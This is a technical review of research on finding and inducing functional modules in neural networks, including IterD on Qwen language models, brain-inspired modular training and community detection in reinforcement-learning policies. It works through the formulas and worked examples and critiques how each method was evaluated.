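Upstream grouping needs a set of inputs, and the choice of inputs affects the groups. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort inputs and neurons at the same time, so they don't have to decide in advance which inputs belong together. They studied three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and grouped the neurons in the feedforward layers, which process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. Each module pairs a set of neurons with a set of texts, and every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module.

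The dataset had 8,400 texts, 1,200 from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. Yu and colleagues used 7,000 to find the modules, without giving the algorithm the category labels, and kept 1,400 for testing. For each neuron and text, they averaged the absolute activation over all tokens, then subtracted the neuron's mean over the texts and divided by its standard deviation. An entry of 1 in the resulting matrix $A$ means the neuron is one standard deviation more active on that text than its average. Averaging over tokens discards the timing of activations, so two neurons can score highly on the same text without being active at the same token.

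The algorithm looks for the partition that maximises $\mathcal{L}=\xi B$, where

$$\xi=\frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in U_k,\;j\in T_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_{k}|U_k||T_k|},\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_{k}1/(|U_k||T_k|)}$$

$U_k$ and $T_k$ are the neurons and texts of module $k$, and $K$ is the number of modules. The first factor, $\xi$, is the mean activation inside modules and would be close to 0 if the partition were unrelated to activity. The second, $B$, is a balance score that drops sharply if any module is very small.

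Take four neurons and four texts, with two modules:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Neuron 2 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | −1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Neuron 4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Suppose module A contains neurons 1 and 2 with texts 1 and 2, and module B contains the rest. The four entries inside A sum to 2.8 and the four inside B sum to 2.6, so $\xi$ is 5.4/8, or 0.675. Since each module covers four entries, $B$ is 2/(1/4 + 1/4) = 4, and $\mathcal{L}$ is 2.7.

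Yu and colleagues call their algorithm Iterative Decoupling, or IterD. It starts from a rough partition, such as one from k-means. Holding the texts fixed, it moves each neuron in turn to the module that makes $\mathcal{L}$ largest. It then holds the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts, repeating both steps until nothing moves. If neuron 3 had started in module A, $\mathcal{L}$ would have been 1.16. The algorithm would have left neurons 1 and 2 in place and moved neuron 3 to B, raising $\mathcal{L}$ to 2.7. No single move would then have raised it further. Like Louvain, IterD chooses each move for its immediate gain, so it can stop before it reaches the best partition.

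Text 2 illustrates a drawback of the balance score. The text activates the neurons of module B more than those of module A, and moving it to B would raise $\xi$ to 0.75. But the modules would then cover two and six entries, which would lower the balance score $B$ to 3 and $\mathcal{L}$ to 2.25, so the text stays in module A.

### How good are the modules?

Yu and colleagues compared IterD with five standard clustering methods, using 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules. IterD had the highest $\mathcal{L}$ for every model and number of modules, which is unsurprising because the other methods are not designed to maximise $\mathcal{L}$. In the 7B model with ten modules, IterD's $\mathcal{L}$ was almost twice that of k-means, but most of the difference came from balance. Mean activation was only 10% higher (0.702 against 0.639), while the balance score was 74% higher. A high $\mathcal{L}$ shows that the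 optimiser works, but it does not show that real modules are equal in size.

In a more independent test on the 1,400 held-out texts, Yu and colleagues averaged the activations of each module's neurons for each text and used only these $K$ averages to predict the text's category with a linear classifier. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression, one of their two classifiers, for IterD and for the best of the other methods.

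| Number of modules | 1.5B: IterD / best other | 3B: IterD / best other | 7B: IterD / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.4% / 54.1% | 55.5% / 50.7% | 60.0% / 52.5% |
| 10 | 72.6% / 71.9% | 74.3% / 72.6% | 75.4% / 73.4% |
| 15 | 81.6% / 77.5% | 81.7% / 77.5% | 82.4% / 79.1% |
| 20 | 82.0% / 79.1% | 81.4% / 78.9% | 81.8% / 79.9% |

IterD always came first, though in the 1.5B model with five modules it led by about three texts. The groups clearly carry information about the kind of text. However, the classifier uses all modules at once, so it can succeed even if no single module is specific to a category. None of the methods IterD was compared with was a random partition, so it is also unclear how much of the accuracy depends on grouping the neurons well. Both of Yu and colleagues' "downstream tasks" are classifiers of this kind, so they measure what can be read from the activations, which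 is still upstream information in Lange and colleagues' sense.

Yu and colleagues also described the modules automatically. For each module, they collected the texts that most activated its neurons and asked a language model what the texts had in common. The answers included algorithmic programming problems, creative writing, "Short, Direct Queries" and texts in languages other than English. The last two describe the form of the input but don't explain what the neurons do with it.

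Another weakness is that the number of modules, $K$, is fixed in advance, and the objective can't be used to choose it. With $N$ neurons, $M$ texts and perfectly equal modules, $B$ equals $NM/K^2$, so doubling $K$ divides $B$ by four. In the 7B model, going from five to ten modules cut $B$ from 145.2 million to 35.9 million. Although $\xi$ rose from 0.445 to 0.702, $\mathcal{L}$ fell by more than half. Yu and colleagues interpret the runs with different $K$ as a hierarchy, in which a programming module in the 3B model divides into more specialised ones, including one for debugging and one for software and systems. But the algorithm doesn't require the modules at $K=20$ to be subdivisions of those at $K=10$, and modules with similar labels may not contain the same neurons.

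Yu and colleagues assign each neuron to one module to capture its primary function, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. Superposition makes it a serious one, because a single neuron can take part in several functions. The rule also guarantees that the modules do not overlap, so the lack of overlap is not evidence against earlier studies that found overlapping sets of neurons for different functions.

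### Switching groups off and retraining them

Lan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community*, did intervene on their groups. Their method, InnerSightNet, divides each layer of an image classifier into communities of nodes, which are neurons in fully connected layers. It counts a connection as present if its weight is far enough from zero, and records positive and negative connections separately. It assumes that all neurons in a community have the same probability of connecting to any given neuron in the adjacent layers. Expectation-maximisation fits this model by alternating between estimating how likely each neuron is to belong to each community and updating the communities' connection probabilities to match. This groups neurons with similar connections, whereas the clustering methods discussed earlier group neurons that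 connect strongly to one another.

In convolutional layers, the nodes are kernels (the filters that produce the channels), and the links depend on how similar the kernels' outputs are on real images. For both kinds of layer, the method tries 1 to 20 communities and keeps the number with the best score. The score combines shared connections, consistent outputs and the pixel-sensitivity measure from Lange and colleagues, so activity influences the result even when the links are based on weights.

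One test network recognised MNIST digits with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, which InnerSightNet divided into 14, 15 and 10 communities. Disabling one first-layer community reduced accuracy on the digit 3 by 32.6%, but on the digits 1 and 2 by less than 6%. Disabling a second-layer community reduced accuracy on the digit 0 by 15.9%. These results suggest specialisation, but Lan and colleagues report no comparison with random groups of the same size. They also inferred roles, such as detecting curves or closed shapes, from which digits lost accuracy and which parts of the image affected the community, but did not test those roles with new predictions.

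The other network distinguished cats from dogs with 98.7% accuracy. Disabling any one community in its second convolutional layer left accuracy at 94.2% or more, but disabling two together reduced it to 69.9%. Testing groups one at a time can therefore miss functions that several groups share. When Lan and colleagues kept only the communities they judged important, 70 of the 224 kernels remained and accuracy was still 93.6%. This suggests those communities together are nearly sufficient for the task. Groups chosen with Hod and colleagues' method did almost as well, with 93.5% accuracy from 81 kernels.

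Lan and colleagues also concluded that one third-layer community contained mostly noise, because disabling it raised accuracy to 98.8%. That is one more image classified correctly in a test set of 1,000. The analysis is also slow. With 128 neurons in a layer, it took about four hours for the fully connected network and seven for the convolutional one.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, made the problem smaller by using much larger nodes. They call a whole weight matrix a module, such as one in an attention layer, which moves information between tokens. They studied Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna, language models with about 7 billion weights each.

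Their links come from skills and pruning, not from co-activation. First, ChatGPT listed which of 53 cognitive skills each question required, for up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. Bhandari and colleagues then pruned the model separately for each dataset, removing the weights whose loss should matter least. A matrix counted as important for a dataset if many of its weights survived and pruning changed accuracy little. Combining the two steps gives the importance $b_{sp}$ of matrix $p$ for skill $s$, and the link between two matrices is

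$$P_{pq}=\sum_{s} b_{sp}\,b_{sq}$$

so matrices that matter for the same skills have strong links. A matrix that survives pruning for every dataset also has strong links to most others, whether or not they work together. Bhandari and colleagues thinned out this dense graph, ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and grouped the matrices that it most often put together.

The communities had statistically distinct mixtures of skills. To test whether this mattered, Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned the models on datasets that matched a community's skills, updating either that community's matrices, an equally large random set, or all matrices. Training all matrices worked best. Training the matched community changed its weights the most but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training the random set.

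This counts against the idea that each community is where the model holds its skills, but it is not decisive. The random sets used matrices of the same type only one or two layers away from the originals, and these may have similar functions. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn something new, and a model might learn a task equally well in matrices it doesn't currently use for it. Disabling the community and measuring which skills get worse would be a more direct test.

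### What co-activation cannot show about causes

Neurons can be active together without contributing to the same result, or to any result. Suppose the invented grid policy had a fifth neuron that copied neuron 3 but had no outgoing weights. It would covary with neurons 3 and 4 as strongly as they do with each other, so upstream clustering would add it to the obstacle group, even though disabling it would not change the policy's output. Conversely, neurons 1 and 3 both control the score of "right", yet their covariance is 0.

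The groups also depend on which situations the recording contains, and an agent's own behaviour influences what it observes next. If the agent's usual route meant that an obstacle was near exactly when the goal was up and to the right, all four neurons would have the same activity, and upstream clustering would put them in one group. Starting the agent from other positions could separate the goal neurons from the obstacle neurons without any change to the network. The correlation graphs that Soligo and colleagues built for policies have the same problem.

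Downstream measures come closer to identifying causes, because a derivative describes how changing a neuron affects the output, but only for small changes. If either of two neurons is enough to push a later neuron to its maximum, a small change in one of them has no effect. Attribution, which Shilov and colleagues use to link the neurons of a language model, can miss redundant neurons like these for the same reason.

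Testing the module that Yu and colleagues label "Algorithmic Programming" would require disabling all its neurons together and checking whether the model stops solving programming problems but can still write a story. Yu and colleagues do not report doing this.

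## Training policy networks to form modules and detecting them

The methods described so far search for modules in networks that were not trained to form them. Soligo and colleagues change the training so that the connections form separate groups, then detect the groups with an algorithm adapted to layered networks. Their evidence comes from policies, whereas most of the evidence so far came from image classifiers and language models.

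### Brain-inspired modular training

The idea comes from brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, developed for small supervised networks. In a brain, a long nerve fibre costs energy, space and time. An artificial network has no such cost. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes neither the outputs nor the usual penalties. Liu and colleagues therefore give every neuron a position and add a penalty for long connections to the training loss:

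$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the network's error on its task, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases have a similar penalty. If all distances were equal, this would be the ordinary L1 penalty.

Adjusting the weights doesn't remove every long connection. Suppose an input at the left edge has a useful weight of 2 to a hidden neuron at the right edge, and an input at the right edge has a weight of 2 to a hidden neuron at the left edge. If the layers are one unit wide and one unit apart, each connection has length √2, and the total penalty is 2 × 2 × √2, or 5.66. Swapping the two hidden neurons would shorten both connections to length 1 and reduce the penalty to 4. Gradient descent would have to reach that arrangement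 by shrinking the useful weights while growing new ones, which would raise the error along the way.

BIMT therefore also swaps the positions of neurons. Every 200 training steps, it ranks the neurons in each layer by the total absolute weight of their connections. For each of the top few, it tries a swap with every other neuron in the layer and keeps the one that most reduces the penalty on connection length, if any does. Each neuron keeps its connections, so the network's outputs stay the same. *Growing Brains* (2023), which applies BIMT to recurrent networks, likewise explains that without swapping, a network that already performs well with long connections would keep them.

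The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, changes during training. For regression tasks, Liu and colleagues set it to 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000, and 0.001 for the last 5,000. The strong middle phase removes connections, and the weak final phase presumably lets the network recover accuracy with those that remain.

In one test, a network had to calculate $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$ from the same four inputs. It formed two separate parts, each connected only to the inputs that its formula needed. But a visibly separate module does not always have its own task. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network combines the modules' outputs for every answer, as in a vote, so it would be wrong to describe each module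 as handling its own range of sums.

On the same task, the network's details depended heavily on chance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the initial weights produced a noticeably different network, although it had the same general tree-like shape.

BIMT reduced classification accuracy only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST digits. It increased regression errors more, in one case from 0.00012 to 0.0013. Liu and colleagues tested only small problems and say it is unclear whether the method works on larger ones.

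### Adapting the penalty to policies

Soligo and colleagues applied this approach to three tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. One is the task with a goal and moving obstacles described at the beginning. In another, the agent must go to the correct one of several keys. The last adds a third dimension to the obstacle task. Soligo and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 32 neurons using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and limits how far the policy can change in one update. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

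Their distance is the straight line between two neurons:

$$d_{ij}=\sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^2+(y_i-y_j)^2}$$

where $x$ is a neuron's position within its layer and $y$ is the height of the layer. The formula printed in the paper adds the two heights instead of subtracting them. This must be a mistake, because the paper gives the range of distances as 1 to √2, which is correct for layers one unit wide and one unit apart. If the heights were added, connections near the output would count as longer than those near the input, and the penalty would fall hardest on the last layer.

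With this range, the longest connection adds only 41% more to the penalty than the shortest one of equal weight. The penalty therefore mostly pushes the policies towards having few connections, and only slightly towards having short ones. In Liu and colleagues' regression networks, by contrast, distances ran from 0.1 to about 2.1, a factor of about 20.

The other change is that the penalty grows with the logarithm of a weight's size. A simple penalty of this kind is

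$$L_{cc}=\lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,\log(1+|w_{ij}|)$$

An L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero equally hard, so it also weakens the connections that the policy relies on. With the logarithm, the push at a given distance is proportional to $1/(1+|w|)$, which is 0.91 for a weight of 0.1 but only 0.25 for a weight of 3. The logarithmic penalty is also smaller for one strong connection than for two weak ones with the same total weight. It is 0.69 for a single weight of 1 and 0.81 for two weights of 0.5, whereas the L1 penalty is the same in both cases.

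Relocation works as in BIMT. After the main training, pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and fine-tuning then lets the remaining weights adjust. The main text gives four million frames for training and two million for fine-tuning, but an appendix gives the split as 80% and 20%.

An earlier version of the work, *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025), explains some of these choices. It used a penalty proportional to weight size, studied only the two-dimensional obstacle task, and suggested fine-tuning to limit the loss of performance.

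| | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One | Three |
| Hidden layers | Two of 64 neurons | Two of 32 neurons |
| Penalty | Distance × weight | Distance × logarithm of weight |
| Detection | Louvain, or one eigenvector | Extended Louvain |
| Fall in return | 13.7% when modules first appeared, 20.6% when all seeds had them | 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% in the three tasks |
| Parameters removed | 85% | About 90% |
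| Extra training time | 23% | 17% |

The versions differ in too many ways to credit the smaller losses to any single change.

### What modularity costs

In the earlier experiments, modules appeared in some seeds at $\lambda$ = 0.0004 and in all of them above 0.0014. Performance began to collapse at 0.0028. The usable range is therefore narrow, and a new task would need its own search. The search took little compute here, because training one agent took less than three minutes on a single graphics card.

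The return fell about as much with a plain L1 penalty as with the distance-weighted one, so the drop seems to come mainly from having fewer effective connections, and arranging them into modules adds little to it. In the final version, when modules emerged, the return fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in two tasks and by 0.8% in the third. A 12.5% drop might be acceptable in a research tool but not in a robot. The modules also belong only to the policy trained with the penalty, so they do not explain a policy that someone has already trained without it.

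Removing 90% of the parameters would leave about 150 of the 1,476 weights and biases in the grid policy described at the beginning. Without the penalty, the networks in the earlier version lost performance once pruning removed more than 10% of their parameters, and with 90% removed they did no better than random actions. Much of the gain in readability may come from having fewer weights, whether or not they form modules, because a patient reader could trace 150 connections by hand.

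The modules in the earlier networks were also only partly separate. They became independent in the second and third layers of weights but still shared features computed in the first. This sharing makes sense for the task. An obstacle blocks the way up only if it is in the agent's column, so a module for vertical movement needs both the horizontal and vertical coordinates. An agent with fully isolated modules would collide more often.

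### Are distance and relocation necessary?

Soligo and colleagues drew the connections of networks trained with either L1 or the distance-weighted penalty, each with and without relocation. Only the networks trained with both the distance-weighted penalty and relocation showed two clearly separate modules in the drawings. They conclude that both the penalty and relocation are necessary.

This is convincing evidence of visual clarity but weaker evidence of modularity. Moving a neuron within its layer changes no connections, so the modularity score Q stays the same. With a plain L1 penalty, positions don't affect training either, so relocation can only improve the drawing. Relocation affects the network itself only when the penalty depends on distance, because the new positions then determine which weights shrink next. An L1 network could therefore have modules even if it looks tangled. Running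 a detection algorithm on all four kinds of network would test for modularity better than looking at them.

There is some evidence that penalizing distance increases modularity as well as improving the drawing. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks whose penalty included distance became steadily more modular as the penalty grew stronger, whereas networks whose penalty ignored distance were most modular at weaker penalties. These networks were not shown to be policies.

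Sparsity alone can produce specialised groups of weights. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained supervised networks on five arithmetic rules at once, without giving neurons positions. The networks had three hidden layers of 300 neurons. To find the weights for a rule, Shi and colleagues silenced each weight separately and selected roughly the quarter in each layer that changed that rule's output most. They then silenced all the other weights.

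The weights selected for a rule preserved nearly all of the accuracy on that rule when the network was trained with a strong L1 penalty, but only part of it without a penalty, even though far more weights were selected. Specialisation grew mainly in the deepest hidden block. The median specialisation score there, which rises as a weight's influence concentrates on fewer rules, was 0.88 with the penalty and 0.28 without it. The first block remained mostly shared, as in the policies.

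A small set of hidden weights was enough to preserve the chosen rule. Accuracy on the other rules fell, but this is less informative because each rule had its own output neurons, and the selection included the weights leading into them. A weight leading to one rule's output cannot affect another rule, so selecting weights for one rule tends to disconnect the outputs of the rest.

Other methods encourage modularity without constraining the wiring. Qian and colleagues derived a penalty on activity that reproduces the effect of their training noise. They found that this effect depends on the ReLU function, since functions that level off for large inputs did not promote modularity in the same way. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes groups of neurons in classifiers compete to be used. Only a few layers of those networks have modules, and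 the paper explicitly does not claim modular computation across a whole network.

### Why Louvain splits a layered module

The Louvain algorithm did not find the two modules that Soligo and colleagues could see. In the earlier version, it split each module further. The researchers suspected the cause was Q's random baseline, which allows for links between neurons in the same layer.

A small change to the two-chain example shows how this happens. Each chain gains a fourth neuron, the cross-link is removed, and the weights along each chain become 1, 0.5 and 1. The chains A1–A2–A3–A4 and B1–B2–B3–B4 are now unconnected, so no sensible method should prefer any other partition to the two whole chains. Their weights total 5, and the partition into two chains has a Q of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

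Cutting each chain in the middle gives four pairs. The links inside the pairs carry 4 of the total weight of 5, or 0.8 of it. Each pair has a quarter of the total node strength, so random wiring would put 1/16 of the weight inside each pair, for a total of 0.25. Q is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Louvain forms the pairs and then stops, since joining the two halves of a chain would lower Q by 0.025.

A baseline that respects the layers removes the error. Suppose random wiring may connect only neurons in adjacent layers and must preserve the total weight between each pair of layers. For two whole chains, it would put half of the weight inside the groups, so the score would still be 0.5. For the four pairs, it would put 0.4 of the weight inside, because links between the second and third layers always cross a boundary. Their score would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the whole chains would score higher.

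The same error probably occurs with real policies. Soligo and colleagues report that the average Q rose by 340% from a baseline of 0.12. If that figure is an increase over the baseline, the new average is 0.53. Two groups can't score above 0.5, so Louvain must then have returned more than two in at least some networks. A high Q was partly a sign that the algorithm had split the modules into smaller groups.

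The first solution took the second eigenvector of the matrix of connection weights and split the neurons at the largest gap between its values. The resulting groups matched the visible modules. However, this method always returns two groups, so someone has to look at the network and count the modules first, which is the step that automatic detection should replace.

### Isolation and correlation alignment

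The final version keeps Louvain but corrects its groups with two other measures. Isolation is the share of the weight touching a module that stays inside it:

$$I_C=\frac{W_C}{W_C+W_C^{\text{out}}}$$

$W_C$ is the total absolute weight of the connections within module $C$, and $W_C^{\text{out}}$ is the same total for connections between the module and the rest of the network. In the original two-chain example, each chain has an internal weight of 2. With a cross-link of weight 0.2, each chain's isolation is 2/2.2, or 0.91. With a cross-link of weight 1, it falls to 2/3, or 0.67. Unlike Q, isolation doesn't use a random baseline, so the absence of links within layers does not distort it.

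Isolation is a poor measure on its own, because putting the entire network into one module gives a perfect score of 1. Correlation alignment counters this by comparing the modules with a second partition, which groups neurons by how strongly their activations correlate while the policy runs. The two partitions will be similar if the activations of neurons in the same structural module also tend to vary together.

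The measure of similarity is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts pairs of neurons. Two partitions agree on a pair if both put its members in the same group or both separate them. Some agreement would arise by chance, and the index corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2}-E}{\frac12\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right]-E},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

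Of the $n$ neurons, $a_i$ are in group $i$ of the structural partition, $b_j$ are in group $j$ of the activity partition, and $n_{ij}$ are in both. The number of pairs among $a$ neurons is $\binom{a}{2} = a(a-1)/2$, and $E$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

In the example with two chains of four neurons, suppose the inputs to the two chains vary independently, so the activity partition consists of the two whole chains. This partition groups 12 pairs of neurons together, six in each chain. Louvain's partition groups four pairs together, all within a chain, so both partitions share these four pairs. Eight neurons form 28 possible pairs, so the expected number of shared pairs by chance is 4 × 12/28, or 1.71. The ARI is (4 − 1.71)/(8 − 1.71), or 0.36.

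The formula printed in the paper leaves out the division by $\binom{n}{2}$. Without it, Louvain's partition would score 1.1, higher than a perfect match, so the omission is presumably a printing error and the results used the correct formula.

### Merging the groups

The extended algorithm starts with Louvain's groups and merges them where this improves isolation and correlation alignment. In the four-neuron chains, it starts with four pairs. Merging A1–A2 with B1–B2 would leave the average isolation at 0.67 and reduce the alignment to 0.09, but merging the two halves of a chain improves both measures.

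| Step | Groups | Average isolation | Correlation alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain's result | 4 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Merge the two halves of chain A | 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Merge the two halves of chain B | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Merge both chains | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The algorithm should stop with two groups, because the last merge would destroy the alignment without improving isolation. Unlike the eigenvector method, it doesn't require anyone to specify the number of groups. In this example, every useful merge improves both measures, so their relative importance doesn't matter. In a real network, a merge might improve one measure and worsen the other, and the result would depend on how the algorithm balances them.

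Merging can repair groups that are too small, but it cannot separate neurons from two modules that Louvain has put into one group. The activity partition also depends on the situations in the recording, as any grouping by activity does, so the algorithm may merge modules that happened to be active together.

### How well does the detection work?

Soligo and colleagues report gains over standard Louvain of 16.8% in isolation and 33.7% in correlation alignment, both in percentage points. Average isolation rose from 0.723 to 0.891, and average alignment rose from 0.314 to 0.651. The variant of the algorithm that they adopted scored 0.916 for isolation and 0.634 for alignment. Even then, the groups found from weights were far from identical to those found from activity.

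Like Yu and colleagues' IterD, the extended algorithm is scored on the quantities it maximises, while standard Louvain maximises something else. The figures therefore provide little evidence about whether the groups are real.

Some of the gain in isolation would occur even in a network without modules. If links connect neurons at random and a partition divides the neurons into $k$ groups of equal total strength, the expected isolation is about $1/(2k-1)$. This is 0.14 for four groups and 0.33 for two, so merging four groups into two more than doubles the score. The values in the policies are much higher, so merging alone does not explain the modules, but it does explain part of the improvement over Louvain. A fairer comparison would merge Louvain's groups at random until both methods had the same number of groups.

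A stronger check would use networks whose modules are known in advance. One could train two policies separately, place them side by side in one network, add a few weak cross-links, shuffle the neurons within each layer and see whether the algorithm recovers the two policies. The regression task that Qian and colleagues used, with four unrelated parts, offers a similar check outside reinforcement learning. The score would be the share of neurons placed in the right group, and would not depend on isolation or alignment. One could strengthen the cross-links gradually and track this score to find the point at which detection fails.

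Running the detection method on a policy with known modules would test the method, but it would not show whether the groups found in an ordinary policy have functions. Isolation and correlation alignment do not show this either, because isolation describes only the wiring and correlation alignment adds only upstream similarity. Shi and colleagues chose weights one at a time and then measured what the chosen set could do together, which at least kept selection separate from testing. In addition to computing their two scores, Soligo and colleagues disabled the detected modules and recorded the agent's moves.

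### Modules in other policies

No other group seems to have published a replication of the pipeline. On their project page, Soligo and colleagues describe a small first attempt to extend it beyond MiniGrid, to the video game Pong. The policy received the coordinates of both paddles and the ball, and the ball's velocity. It formed a single module, which ignored the velocity but still used the position of the opponent's paddle. A single module is a reasonable result because a paddle moves along only one axis, and the eigenvector method would have split that module in two. But the experiment used only one seed, with no tuning, pruning or fine-tuning, and Soligo and colleagues call the results initial.

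A larger study, *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam, 2026), built modules into the policy. It used spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses, and assigned each neuron to a group with a fixed role. A controller group receives the observation, each action has its own group, and two latent groups are meant to hold internal state. The groups do not need to be detected because they are defined before training, which then shapes the connections to fit them.

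Ramavarapu and colleagues compared three ways of limiting connections between groups of neurons. One starts with few such connections, another allows only those from the controller, and the third adds a learning rule that weakens connections through which activity leaks out of a group. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the rule raised the average return during training by 65 to 87 across three types of spiking neuron, compared with the same network without it. Modularity therefore doesn't always reduce performance. The contrast with MiniGrid may have more to do with the baselines, since these networks began with groups and learned by local rules, whereas Soligo and colleagues added a penalty to an ordinary network that already learned well.

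The results for the latent groups are a reason for caution when inferring function from structure. Ramavarapu and colleagues preregistered a plan and tested 240 trained CartPole networks in two ways. When they disconnected the latent groups entirely, the typical return fell by 31 to 287 in every condition. When they cut only the connections leading out of the latent groups, the return hardly changed in most conditions and rose by 47 in one.

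This happened because each neuron divides a fixed amount of output among its targets. Removing the latent groups therefore sent all of the controller's output to the action groups, which upset the balance the policy had learned. The latent groups had mostly been absorbing signal, without computing anything the policy used. Testing only complete removal would have wrongly suggested that they performed an important part of the task.

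The one exception occurred in a non-spiking version of the network trained with the new rule. Cutting the output of one latent group reduced the return by 77, and cutting that of the other reduced it by 117, but cutting both reduced it by only 3, apparently because the two outputs balanced each other. Testing the groups only one at a time would have exaggerated their importance.

In the same study, Ramavarapu and colleagues also tested how much separation between groups works best. They used a different design without latent groups and varied the share of possible connections between groups from 0 to 0.5. The best share was 0 on CartPole and on Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part arm, but 0.025 on LunarLander, in which it lands a spacecraft. Performance often rose and fell irregularly across the range tested. A detection method that rewards isolation without limit might therefore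 misrepresent a policy that depends on a few connections between its parts.

A policy's wiring can also come from outside the task. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a policy that controls a simulated fly and takes its connections from a map of the fly's brain. Its sensory, central and motor neurons developed clearly different patterns of activity. The same analysis found almost uniform activity in a second policy with the same number of neurons and connections but random wiring.

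The comparison with random wiring shows that the method of analysis does not produce the differences by itself, a control that the MiniGrid experiments lack. It doesn't show that modules cause the differences, because random wiring also changes how many links each neuron has and how many steps separate the senses from the muscles, and either could affect the activity. A better control would preserve both and disrupt only the grouping of neurons into modules.

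## Testing what a policy module does by changing its weights

Soligo and colleagues test what a detected module does by changing its parameters before the agent starts an episode, then counting the agent's moves and their outcomes. They either set every weight and bias in the module to −50 (saturation) or reverse the sign of each one (negation).

### What the two interventions do to a network

Suppose a module in a grid policy contains the output neurons for "up" and "down" and some ReLU neurons in both hidden layers, with no connections from outside. After saturation, each of its neurons in the second hidden layer multiplies its inputs, which are zero or positive, by −50 and adds a bias of −50. The sum is always negative, so the ReLU returns 0. The output neurons are left with only their bias of −50, so "up" and "down" score −50 whatever the agent observes. The policy chooses moves with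 probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, so it almost never moves up or down when the other moves score around 0.

Neurons that use tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1, get stuck near one of those extremes instead. The output can then be very low or very high, depending on the signs along the way.

Negation leaves the module sensitive to the observation. If the neurons have no biases and use a function $f$ with $f(-z)=-f(z)$, such as tanh, then for three layers of weights

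$$(-W_3)\,f\big((-W_2)\,f(-W_1x)\big)=-W_3\,f\big(W_2\,f(W_1x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the observation and $W_1$ to $W_3$ are the weights. The scores change sign, so the agent prefers "down" whenever it used to prefer "up". With four layers of weights, the signs would cancel and nothing would change. Biases and ReLU neurons break this symmetry, so negation usually produces a scrambled module, not an exact opposite.

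### What the agent does without a module

The earlier version of the study used a milder saturation value of −5 on one policy for the obstacle task. The table gives the results over 1,000 episodes. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | Intact policy | Left/right module disabled | Up/down module disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that are up or down | 48% | 100% | 0% |
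| Share of moves that are left or right | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| Moves that end in failure | 9–11% | 8% | 8% |
| Moves that reach the goal | 19–24% | 1% | 2% |
| Average return | 0.688 | 0.151 | 0.176 |
| Episodes that end in failure | 31% | 85% | 82% |
| Moves per episode | about 3 | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 |

Soligo and colleagues report that disabling one module doesn't raise the proportion of moves ending in failure, and they conclude that the other module can still choose the best of its own moves. But the agent then makes more than three times as many moves per episode, so it has more opportunities to fail, and it fails in more than 80% of episodes.

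The final version has the same pattern. In one network, saturating a module reduced the average return from 0.77 to 0.40, so the share of unsuccessful episodes rose from about 23% to 60%. These returns match the published successes and failures taken together, so the failures appear to include episodes that ran out of time.

An agent that moves only up and down cannot reach a goal in another column, so the low return is not in itself evidence against the modules. In the earlier experiment, the agent and the goal started in random cells of a 4×4 grid, so the goal was in the agent's column in about 3 of 15 cases, or 20%. The agent that could move only up and down succeeded in 15.1% of all episodes, which is about three quarters of those with a reachable goal. The agent that could move only left and right reached about 88% of its reachable goals.

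The intact policy reached 69% of all goals, including more distant ones. The remaining module therefore still steered well, which is better evidence of independence than the failure rate per move.

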